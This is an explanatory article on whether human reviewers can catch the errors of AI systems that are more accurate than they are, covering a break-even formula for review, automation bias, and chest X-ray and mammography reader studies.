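# Human detection of errors by AI systems that outperform them on average

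## What it takes to catch the errors of a more accurate system

In human review of AI output, a person sees what an AI system has produced and can accept, change or reject it before anyone acts on it. Radiologists review the marks that software puts on a scan, judges review risk scores, and programmers review code that language models have written. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the purpose of oversight is to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Review is easy to justify when the person knows the job better than the machine, but harder when the machine is right more often, because the reviewer can then do damage as well as good.

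*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 80 online workers read reviews of Chicago hotels and decided which ones were fake. Working alone, they were right 51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. A simple classifier, trained on the words of other reviews, was right 87% of the time. A worker asked to correct the classifier would have to find some of its mistakes, about 13 in every 100 reviews, without overturning many of its 87 correct verdicts. In another experiment on detecting deception, reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%. They would have come close to 89% if they had accepted every prediction.

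### The four outcomes of review

Reviewing a single output can end in four ways. If the output is wrong, the reviewer either catches the error or misses it. If the output is correct, the reviewer either keeps it or replaces it with a wrong answer.

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The correction rate is the share that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. On a yes-or-no question the two rates are the same, since rejecting a wrong "no" leaves only "yes". On an open question they can differ a good deal, because a physician, for example, may reject a wrong diagnosis and then settle on another wrong one. The wrongful override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

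The same calculation applies when an AI system, rather than a person, does the overriding. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) studied AI answers to 150 competition-mathematics questions, where a further round of AI work could override an initial majority vote. They call a corrected error a "rescue" and a correct answer made wrong a "regression". The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Their results also show why the two counts should be reported separately. When programs written by the model overrode the vote, two settings raised accuracy by similar amounts (2.15 and 2.59 percentage points), but one caused 0.67 regressions per 100 cases and the other caused none.

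The best-known reason people miss a system's errors is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) explains that the Act uses the term and requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible.

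A reviewer who passes an AI's error may have made the same mistake independently, though, so a passed error does not prove automation bias. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this objection to studies that count every agreement with an AI output as reliance. Experimenters can distinguish reliance from independent mistakes by asking for a judgment first, then showing the AI's answer and recording who switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this design and reserves "over-reliance" for people who abandon a correct answer to follow wrong advice. It describes keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice as "incorrect self-reliance", a sign of automation neglect, which means giving the output less weight than it deserves. Algorithm aversion is one possible cause.

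### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the accuracy of the AI alone, *c* the correction rate and *w* the rate of wrongful overrides. The reviewer leaves a share *a*(1 − *w*) of all outputs correct and turns a further share (1 − *a*)*c* from wrong to right. So:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting *a* gives the change that review brings about, (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*. This is positive only if

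*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which equals the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It rises steeply as the AI improves because each additional correct output adds to those the reviewer could spoil and leaves fewer errors to fix.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs, correcting 40% of the errors and spoiling 5% of the correct outputs. If the AI is 80% accurate, the reviewer corrects 80 of its 200 errors and spoils 40 of its 800 correct outputs, which raises accuracy to 84%. If the AI is 90% accurate, the same reviewer corrects 40 of its 100 errors and spoils 45 of its 900 correct outputs, which lowers accuracy to 89.5%.

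| AI accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Accuracy after review | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 200 | 25 | 67.5% | 1 |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 84% | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 89.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 49.5 | 94.45% | 99 |

This reviewer has a ratio of 8, and so improves any system with an accuracy below about 88.9% and worsens any system above it. To improve a system with 99% accuracy, a reviewer with the same correction rate could spoil no more than about one in 250 correct outputs. Even a reviewer who corrected every error could wrongly override only about 1% of correct outputs.

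Real reviewers often fall short of much lower ratios. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues covered ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake headlines. The AI was right in 77% of cases, which puts the break-even ratio at about 3.3. In 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person had started out with the right answer, and people kept that answer 80% of the time. But in another 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person had started out wrong, and people took the AI's advice only 34% of the time.

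If people keep any answer the AI agrees with, as the model of Berger and colleagues assumes, these figures imply that people corrected about 45% of the AI's errors and overrode about 18% of its correct outputs, a ratio of 2.5. By the same calculation, people alone were right in about 69% of cases, people with AI advice in about 73.5%, and the AI alone in 77%. These are averages, and results differed between tasks. In judging the sentiment of book reviews, for instance, people (88%) were more accurate than the AI (84%).

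### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which evaluates a risk score shown to judges deciding on bail, uses a more general loss that equals the error rate when false positives and false negatives are given equal weight. Often one kind of error is worse than the other, and human review can then be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy.

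Write *E* for the harm that a reviewer averts by correcting an AI error and *S* for the harm that a reviewer causes by spoiling a correct output. Review reduces total harm if

*c*/*w* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [*S*/*E*]

At 99% accuracy, the reviewer in the table corrects 4 errors and spoils 49.5 correct outputs in every 1,000. Review is worthwhile if correcting an error matters more than about 12.4 times as much as spoiling a correct output. If the AI's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's errors are unnecessary follow-up examinations, many people would accept that trade-off. If the reviewer also dismisses real cancers the software found, *S* is no longer small, and the case for review weakens.

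The calculation should also include reviewers' time. If the time spent on each case is worth *k*, the condition becomes (1 − *a*)*cE* > *awS* + *k*. At 99% accuracy and a correction rate of 40%, reviewers read an average of 250 cases for each correction, so the benefit of that correction must exceed the value of the time spent on all 250 cases plus the harm from the correct outputs they spoil.

*E* should be the harm from the errors that reviewers actually find, which may be quite different from the harm of the AI's average error. A reviewer who fixes obvious but harmless errors and misses subtle, dangerous ones has a respectable correction rate but is of little use. Catching an error can also have value even if the reviewer doesn't correct it. For example, a clerk who stops a suspicious payment has prevented a loss, even without knowing the right amount.

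### How a less accurate person can still find errors

Complementarity means that people and AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. When the AI is the better of the two, this is the same as the break-even condition. Human–AI combinations did not meet this standard on average in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

Catching a more accurate system's errors is difficult largely because the cases in which only the AI is right outnumber those in which only the person is right. As a share of all cases, the difference is exactly *a* − *p*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is the person's. A reviewer who settles every disagreement in their own favour therefore lowers accuracy from *a* to *p*. To improve on the AI alone, the reviewer has to identify the disagreements in which their own answer is better.

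Some researchers, including Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat review as a signal detection problem. This approach distinguishes between sensitivity, which is a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias, which is their general readiness to reject outputs. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical changes only their response bias, so they catch more errors but also wrongly reject more correct outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) accordingly defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

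A less accurate person may be able to catch a more accurate system's errors for several reasons, the simplest being that people and machines make different mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared the majority answer of several people with that of GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, on questions of knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The majority answer was right on 49.9% of the questions and the model's on 68.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so picking the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. But the same figures imply that only the model was right on roughly 28% of the questions. Choosing between the two answers by their stated confidence raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points, partly because the model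 was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

A reviewer may also know something that the AI does not. Child-welfare hotline staff hear the call, while the risk score that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied comes from administrative records. A call worker whose forecasts are worse on average can still recognise when a score does not fit what the caller has described. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work which warns researchers against assuming complementarity wherever a person and a model work together, and advises them to identify its source, such as different information, different objectives or a different model of the world.

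How much a reviewer's private information helps depends on how much of it the AI lacks. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the value of a source of information as the largest reduction in expected loss it makes possible. A reviewer can then contribute at most the value of the reviewer's information and the AI's output together, minus the value of the AI's output alone. Actual reviewers achieve less because they do not combine the two optimally. For example, a physician may treat a test result as a new reason to agree with the AI when its recommendation already takes that result into account, an error Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. In their model, if AI systems keep improving and people do not get better at using them, the AI alone eventually does best, however little its information overlaps with the person's. That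 result assumes that people's habits stay fixed, but training or a better interface might change them.

Finally, an answer can be easier to check than to produce. Few people could find the prime factors of a large number by hand, but anyone with a calculator can multiply two proposed factors and check the product. In such cases, a person's accuracy at the original task is a poor guide to how well they can check answers. Some experimental evidence suggests that ease of checking matters. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that the easier an explanation made it to notice an AI's mistake, the less people over-relied on the AI, although the groups added for this exploratory test had only 15 and 16 members.

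*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar benefit from giving people material to check. Participants fact-checked claims on which an AI assistant had low confidence. When they saw the evidence the assistant had gathered, but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the assistant judged correctly. On claims it judged wrongly, their accuracy did not fall (61.5% without the evidence, 64.0% with it).

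However, a check is useful only to the extent that it tests whether the answer is right for the question asked. Ma and Zhang note that a program can run successfully without solving the original problem.

### Natural errors, inserted errors and errors found by search

Studies of review differ in where the AI's errors come from, and this affects what their results mean. The system makes natural errors itself, in use or on a test. The hotline's risk scores contained natural errors because an unplanned software fault had fed wrong inputs into the model. Inserted errors are ones that experimenters deliberately put in an output. Adversarial search automatically searches for inputs on which a particular system fails.

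Planting errors is convenient because experimenters know the truth in every case, can choose the kind and number of errors, and can show the same error to many reviewers. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In the data of Berger and colleagues, the AI's natural errors tended to fall on cases that people also found hard. When a first person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer chose correctly 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% of the time if the AI was wrong. A study that relied on errors planted in otherwise easy cases would therefore overstate how often people catch real ones.

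An error found by adversarial search shows that a weakness exists, but not how often it matters in ordinary use. If an opponent can exploit the weakness at will, the system's average accuracy is no longer a good guide to its accuracy on the cases a reviewer will see.

Many experiments also include a far higher proportion of errors than occurs in practice. Suppose that half of the outputs in an experiment are wrong. The AI is then 50% accurate, and a participant who is right 60% of the time outperforms it. The break-even ratio is 1, so any reviewer who corrects errors at a higher rate than they spoil correct outputs will appear to help. The reviewer in the table would raise accuracy from 50% to 67.5% in this experiment but lower the accuracy of a 99% accurate system by more than four points. The same problem arises with natural errors if researchers select for them. Xu and colleagues, for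 instance, tested their methods of assistance on 191 items chosen for the model's low confidence, and the model alone was right on only 37.7% of the test portion.

People may also search differently when there is less to find. The closest evidence comes from radiology studies that did not examine AI advice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, but laboratory work has found a similar pattern. *The optimal use of computer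 aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

When errors are rare, reviewers can become more reluctant to flag anything, which reduces false alarms as well as catches. In the study by Evans and colleagues, false alarms were also less common in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, though this difference was not statistically significant. If reviewers treated AI errors as these radiologists treated cancers, the ratio of catches to false alarms would rise only from about 3.3 to 3.5, while the break-even ratio would rise from 1 to 99. An experiment with many errors can still be informative if it reports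 the correction rate and the rate of wrongful overrides separately, because readers can then get a rough estimate by putting a realistic accuracy into the formula. Final accuracy alone, or the correction rate alone, is not enough for that calculation.

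## Chest X-rays: radiologists given a more accurate algorithm

In a large radiology experiment, the AI was more accurate than most of the people using it, and its errors occurred naturally. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. For some readings, the radiologists also saw predictions from CheXpert, an algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the study in 2023 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which was not peer-reviewed, and revised it in August 2026.

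For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to show how likely they thought it was, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The experiment measures how far the algorithm's probability shifted a radiologist's own estimate, and whether the shift brought that estimate closer to the right answer. It gives no catch rate or rate of wrongful overrides, because the radiologists were not accepting or rejecting a finished diagnosis.

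Every radiologist saw the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues independently varied whether the radiologist also saw the algorithm's predictions and the patient's clinical history, so some saw both and some saw neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm, CheXpert, uses only the image, so the history gave radiologists information it lacked. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely.

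The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 different patients, 15 per condition. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam each read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The gaps gave them time to forget, which seems to have worked, since the predictions shown in one session did not shift readings in later sessions towards those predictions. In the third, 35 radiologists each read 50 patients without the algorithm and then again with it, which mixes the effect of the predictions with the effect of a second look.

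### Whether the algorithm was more accurate

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. So Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudiness in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (affecting the heart or the centre of the chest). On average, each was present in about 15% of patients.

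By this standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and CheXpert scored 0.85. A statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the algorithm's scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings added useful information.

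The algorithm's lead depends on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists with the average of the other participants' readings, CheXpert beat only 43% of radiologists if those readings used the clinical history, and 48% if they did not. The two standards could differ widely, with 51% of the X-rays abnormal overall by the participants' average reading and 19% by the specialists'. The specialists are probably the better judges, and a standard made from participants' readings favours anyone who shares the participants' habits. But "more accurate" here means closer to expert opinion, which may differ from the disease the patient had.

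### Effects of the predictions

Without the algorithm or the history, the radiologists' probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the standard, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the algorithm's, but no closer to the standard. The average distance from the standard increased by an estimated 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, which makes an improvement of more than about 2% unlikely. Readings also took about six seconds longer with the predictions, on top of roughly two and a half minutes.

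Clinical history reduced the distance between radiologists' readings and the specialists' standard by 0.009, or 4%. This gain is less certain because the specialists who set the standard had also seen the history. When the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, the history no longer helped, and the algorithm's predictions made readings worse by 0.019. Across the other standards, the effect of the predictions ranged from improving readings by 0.006 to worsening them by 0.008.

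In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found in the same data that accuracy over 15 findings rose slightly with AI, from 90.09% to 90.61%. He counted a reading as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy is a weak measure here because most findings are rare. The prevalence figures in Agarwal and colleagues imply that about 6% of these findings were present, so a reader who declared everything absent would have been right about 94% of the time.

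The average effect was near zero because improvements in some cases offset losses in others. When the algorithm gave a probability close to zero, radiologists with access to it did better. When it gave an intermediate probability, their own probabilities and follow-up decisions got worse. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by what the radiologist had thought without AI. The predictions improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent. Regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern, because a radiologist who does unusually well on a first reading will tend to do worse on the next, with or without AI. Sorting by the algorithm's probability avoids this problem.

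Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on whether radiologists noticed the algorithm's mistakes. Their paper, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the same participants. On the whole, the radiologists could not reliably tell the algorithm's bad predictions from its good ones. When the algorithm was within 20 percentage points of the specialists' probability, seeing its prediction reduced the radiologists' own error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, in only 371 readings, their error rose by 16.8 points. The harm grew steadily between these extremes, although not all individual findings followed the pattern.

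Algorithm predictions that were 40 to 60 points too high increased the radiologists' error by 5 points, while predictions that were too low by the same amount reduced it by about 2. This is possibly because the radiologists tended to give higher probabilities than the specialists did, so a low prediction offset their bias.

### How the radiologists combined two opinions

If people used the predictions perfectly, the extra information could not make them less accurate on average. To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

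The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A radiologist estimates the odds from the X-ray and any history, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the algorithm's output to get the new odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the algorithm gives that output for patients with the finding than for patients without it. It has to be calculated from patients who look the same to the radiologist, because otherwise the new odds count twice some of the evidence the radiologist has already used.

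Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then allows each part to have its own weight:

log(reported odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The correct posterior, meaning the probability that follows from all the evidence, has *b* = *d* = 1 and the right likelihood ratio. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*. Signal dependence neglect, a more general form of correlation neglect, means using a likelihood ratio that wrongly treats two readings of the same image as independent evidence.

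Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the algorithm gives 30%. If the algorithm's probabilities are accurate and already account for everything the radiologist noticed, the radiologist should lower their estimate to 30%.

A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent will count the shadow twice and raise their own 40% estimate instead. The algorithm's 30% is twice the usual 15%, so it looks like further evidence that the finding is present. In odds, 30% is 0.43 and 15% is 0.18, so the likelihood ratio is 2.43. Multiplying the radiologist's odds of 0.67 by 2.43 gives 1.62, or a probability of 62%.

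Suppose 30 of 100 such patients have the finding, and the radiologist reports it whenever he or she judges it more than 50% likely. Without the algorithm, the radiologist reports it in no one and is wrong about 30 patients. With the algorithm, the radiologist reports it in everyone and is wrong about 70, even though the algorithm's advice was exactly right.

| How the radiologist uses the 30% prediction | Final probability | Average distance from the truth |
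|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% | 0.46 |
| Combines it correctly | 30% | 0.42 |
| Gives it too little weight (*b* = 0.26) | 37% | 0.45 |
| Treats it as independent evidence | 62% | 0.55 |
| Makes both mistakes (*b* = 0.26) | 46% | 0.48 |

The third row shows why automation neglect alone does no harm in this model, as long as radiologists give their own reading its full weight. They adjust their assessment in the right direction but too little, so whenever they change a decision, the change is correct. Treating their own reading and the algorithm's as independent can make them adjust in the wrong direction. In the last row, giving the algorithm little weight limits the harm from that mistake.

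To find out which mistakes the radiologists made, Agarwal and colleagues used the second and third versions of the experiment, in which the same radiologist read the same case with and without AI. They used machine learning to estimate the correct probability given both the radiologist's own reading and the algorithm's, and used other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for noise. The model fitted the data best when it assumed signal dependence neglect, meaning that radiologists ignored the overlap between their own information and the algorithm's. Its misfit statistic was 3.3, against 29 and 32 for two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the algorithm and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. When the algorithm gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correct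 updating would have lowered them, and only the version with signal dependence neglect reproduced this pattern.

According to the model, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the predictions increased the distance from the standard by 0.042. In another 25.1%, the radiologist should move in the right direction without going too far, and the distance fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the radiologist might overshoot, and the distance rose by 0.032. The average change across all readings was almost zero. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the distance would have fallen by about 0.077, roughly a third of its usual size. The sorting again relies on the radiologists' unaided readings, so regression to the mean may have exaggerated the differences between the groups.

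The evidence for automation neglect is weaker. Before estimating the two weights, Agarwal and colleagues tried adjusting each radiologist's probabilities to match how often findings were present by the specialists' standard. The weights were then almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. The version with signal dependence neglect still fitted better than the others, but all of them fitted much worse than without the adjustment. Agarwal and colleagues also had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

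### Dividing the cases between radiologist and algorithm

If radiologists misuse the predictions, a hospital might do better by choosing for each case between the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues used the algorithm's probability for a case to pick the option with the lowest total cost from diagnostic errors and radiologists' time. They valued a reading at $10 and, based on the radiologists' follow-up decisions, weighted a false alarm half as heavily as a missed finding.

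A radiologist using AI was rarely the best choice. When the algorithm gave a probability near zero, seeing it helped radiologists, but the algorithm alone was still better. When the algorithm was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the predictions. Compared with giving every case to an unaided radiologist, the policy with the fewest costly errors also saves about $4.90 per patient.

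The policy works because the algorithm's uncertainty shows where a person can help, which was not true of the language model that Xu and colleagues tested. It keeps radiologists away from cases that fail the break-even condition, where they would spoil more correct outputs than they would fix wrong ones. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the best policy would instead let the algorithm decide only 21% of cases alone, even if a missed finding cost $10,000, and would give the rest to radiologists who saw its predictions.

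Nobody tested the policy on patients, and it handles only one finding at a time, whereas a real report covers many. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were getting only those that were difficult for the algorithm. Because the algorithm rarely gave probabilities above 80%, the study provides little evidence about who should decide when the algorithm gives a high probability of an abnormality.

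### Differences between radiologists

About 48% of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study improved with AI, so a hospital might want to give the predictions only to radiologists who benefit. Yu and colleagues tried to identify those radiologists in advance. Across all findings, the effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4 points, on a scale of 0 to 100. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict who would benefit.

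Yu and colleagues found no significant relationship between radiologists' unaided skill and how much they benefited from AI. They measured each radiologist's unaided error on one set of patients and the benefit from AI on another, to avoid regression to the mean. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit much more. Better radiologists generally remained better after everyone received AI.

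Martin reached a somewhat different conclusion by adding a second trait, calibration, measured as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. This may be because people who know how reliable they are can better judge when to defer. But calibration alone did not predict who gained more, and its effect was no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration or looked only at a group of 140 radiologists, so hospitals could not yet use it to decide who should see the predictions.

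### Newer algorithms and longer experience

CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave the radiologists only probabilities, without marking the suspicious area on the image. Yu and colleagues suggest that explanations or fuller reports might help radiologists recognise inaccurate predictions. A more accurate algorithm would make fewer errors, but this alone would not stop people from counting the same evidence twice, since the algorithm's probability was already correct in the worked example.

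The participants had little time to get to know the algorithm. Before they began, they read about its accuracy and studied 50 example X-rays with its predictions. About 60% had used other AI tools in radiology. In the version with four sessions, the predictions were no more helpful in later sessions than in earlier ones, and paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. The study did not test what radiologists would learn from using one system every day for years.

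Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may have become more willing to accept false ones. The rate of agreement does not show which.

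Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham also looked at patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of their follow-up scans within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots.

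## Mammography: wrong AI prompts and overruled correct ones

Breast screening looks for cancer in women who have no symptoms. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK programme, in which women aged 50 to 70 have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two trained readers, often radiologists, look at each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where other readers or a panel make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers recommend recall. Germany and Sweden use a consensus discussion for the same purpose.

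Some women get the all-clear at screening and later turn out to have cancer. An interval cancer is found between screening rounds, usually because the woman notices symptoms, and a next-round cancer is found at the following screening. Neither necessarily means that a reader made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no abnormality in 82 of them.

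Mammography allows a more direct test of human review than the chest X-ray experiment did. Biopsies and years of follow-up show who had cancer, and the recall decision is yes or no, so researchers can count the AI errors that readers caught and the correct outputs they overruled.

AI reads mammograms better than radiologists in some settings but not in others. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI alone had an AUC of 0.87 in reader experiments, against 0.81 for radiologists. The same review found that AI and radiologists performed about equally when it compared AI with the radiologists' original decisions on consecutive women in real screening programmes. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a cohort of more than 26,000 mammograms in which the AI's all-clears were about as reliable as the radiologists', but the AI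 recalled more women.

### Cancers that readers missed when the AI missed them

The eye-tracking study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms chosen to include real mistakes by a commercial AI system. Ten UK screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI's prompts, which mark suspicious areas and score each one out of 100. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

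The median reader found 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed when reading without AI, but only 39% when reading with it. The 39% is the catch rate for missed cancers. The median reader missed the other 61% with AI, but would have missed about 29% anyway, so the AI or something else that changed between the rounds accounts for roughly 32 percentage points.

Readers also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second on these mammograms (0.44 against 0.47). This change is small compared with the large fall in sensitivity, so less searching probably doesn't fully explain the fall. A reader may look straight at a faint abnormality but decide against a recall because the AI has not marked it.

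The results for false alarms are harder to interpret. Among the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, although one might expect false prompts to cause more false alarms. The prompts' low scores may have reassured the readers. The AI marked any area that scored at least 10, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had prompts scoring 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without AI, but only two did with it.

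Readers therefore recalled fewer women in both groups. A general reluctance to recall in the second round could produce the same pattern. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the cases again. Taib told Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which is some evidence that the order of the rounds was not the only cause. But the set contained just six healthy women whom the AI had correctly cleared, and starting half the readers with AI would have separated the two effects better.

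The AI was right in only 32 of the 60 cases, because Taib and colleagues had selected cases to include its failures. The study therefore does not test readers against a system that outperforms them. Readers who noticed how often the AI was wrong may have trusted it less than they would in a clinic, where its mistakes are much rarer. If so, the study would understate how much readers' performance suffers each time the AI misses a cancer.

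A set with many cancers can also distort the comparison in the other direction, by changing how people read without AI. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured this with 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They compared radiologists' original decisions in ordinary screening with those of study radiologists, who read the set first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

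| Who made the decision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct decisions in this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% | 79.8% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 74.1% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 80.5% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 82.5% |

Nobody told the study radiologists how many of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common it was and, without meaning to, became more willing to recall women. This fits the finding by Evans and colleagues that radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancers are common, although the rise in false alarms was much larger here. The study radiologists may also have recalled more women because they lacked the information about symptoms and earlier biopsies that the original radiologists had, and because their decisions could not harm a patient.

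The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and seeing its output moved the radiologists back towards how they read in ordinary screening. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. They were most likely to drop a finding when its signs were subtle. One reader changed 66 assessments from positive to negative after seeing the AI's output, and 25 of those assessments were of women with cancer.

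In this set, the AI alone was more accurate than the study radiologists, even when they used it, though using it did make them more accurate. The AI did not clearly outperform the original radiologists. It found more cancers than they did but also raised more false alarms. In ordinary screening, almost everyone is healthy, so the original radiologists' higher specificity would have made them more accurate than the AI.

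Two-thirds of the women in the eye-tracking study had cancer, which may have made the readers unusually willing to recall women in the first round. If so, the starting figure of 71% is too high, and part of the fall to 39% could be a return to the readers' usual caution. The study cannot show how large that part is.

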